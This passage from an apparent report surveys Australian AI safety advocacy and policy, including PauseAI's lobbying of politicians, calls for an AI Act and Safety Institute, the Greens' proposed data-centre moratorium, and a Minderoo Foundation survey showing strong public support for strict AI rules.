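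Its volunteers spend much of their time approaching politicians directly. In December 2025, after emails from volunteers and a question at a public meeting, five politicians signed the Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In February 2026 the group joined activists from 14 other countries in urging delegates at India's AI summit to give priority to safety. PauseAI reported that together they gathered 2,000 signatures. In April the group emailed every federal Liberal member of parliament and senator about existential risk.

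Other Australian groups ask for regulation rather than a halt. Before the 2025 federal election, Good Ancestors' *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* argued for an AI Act and a national AI Safety Institute. The government announced such an institute late that year. In April 2026 it responded to a Senate committee's November 2024 report on AI. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Hunter Jay (2026), who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, accused the government of ignoring physical dangers from advanced AI and moving far too slowly, though he hoped the new institute would improve matters.

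The word "moratorium" has also returned to Australian politics with a different meaning. In *Protect Australians From AI*, the Australian Greens demand an immediate moratorium on building and approving new AI data centres until the country has suitable regulations. The party mainly objects to lost jobs, the use of creators' work and personal data without consent, and secret automated decisions in areas such as healthcare and housing. A ban on local data centres would not stop companies from training more capable systems abroad.

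The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation that wants clear and enforceable rules, has asked the public about regulation more directly than Roy Morgan did for Samoylov. Calabrese (2026) describes its January 2026 survey of 2,010 adults in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*. Most respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, but the most popular policy was a balance between safety and innovation. When the foundation removed that option and made people choose between strict and minimal rules, 69% favoured strict ones. Only 9% had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the government's National AI Plan.
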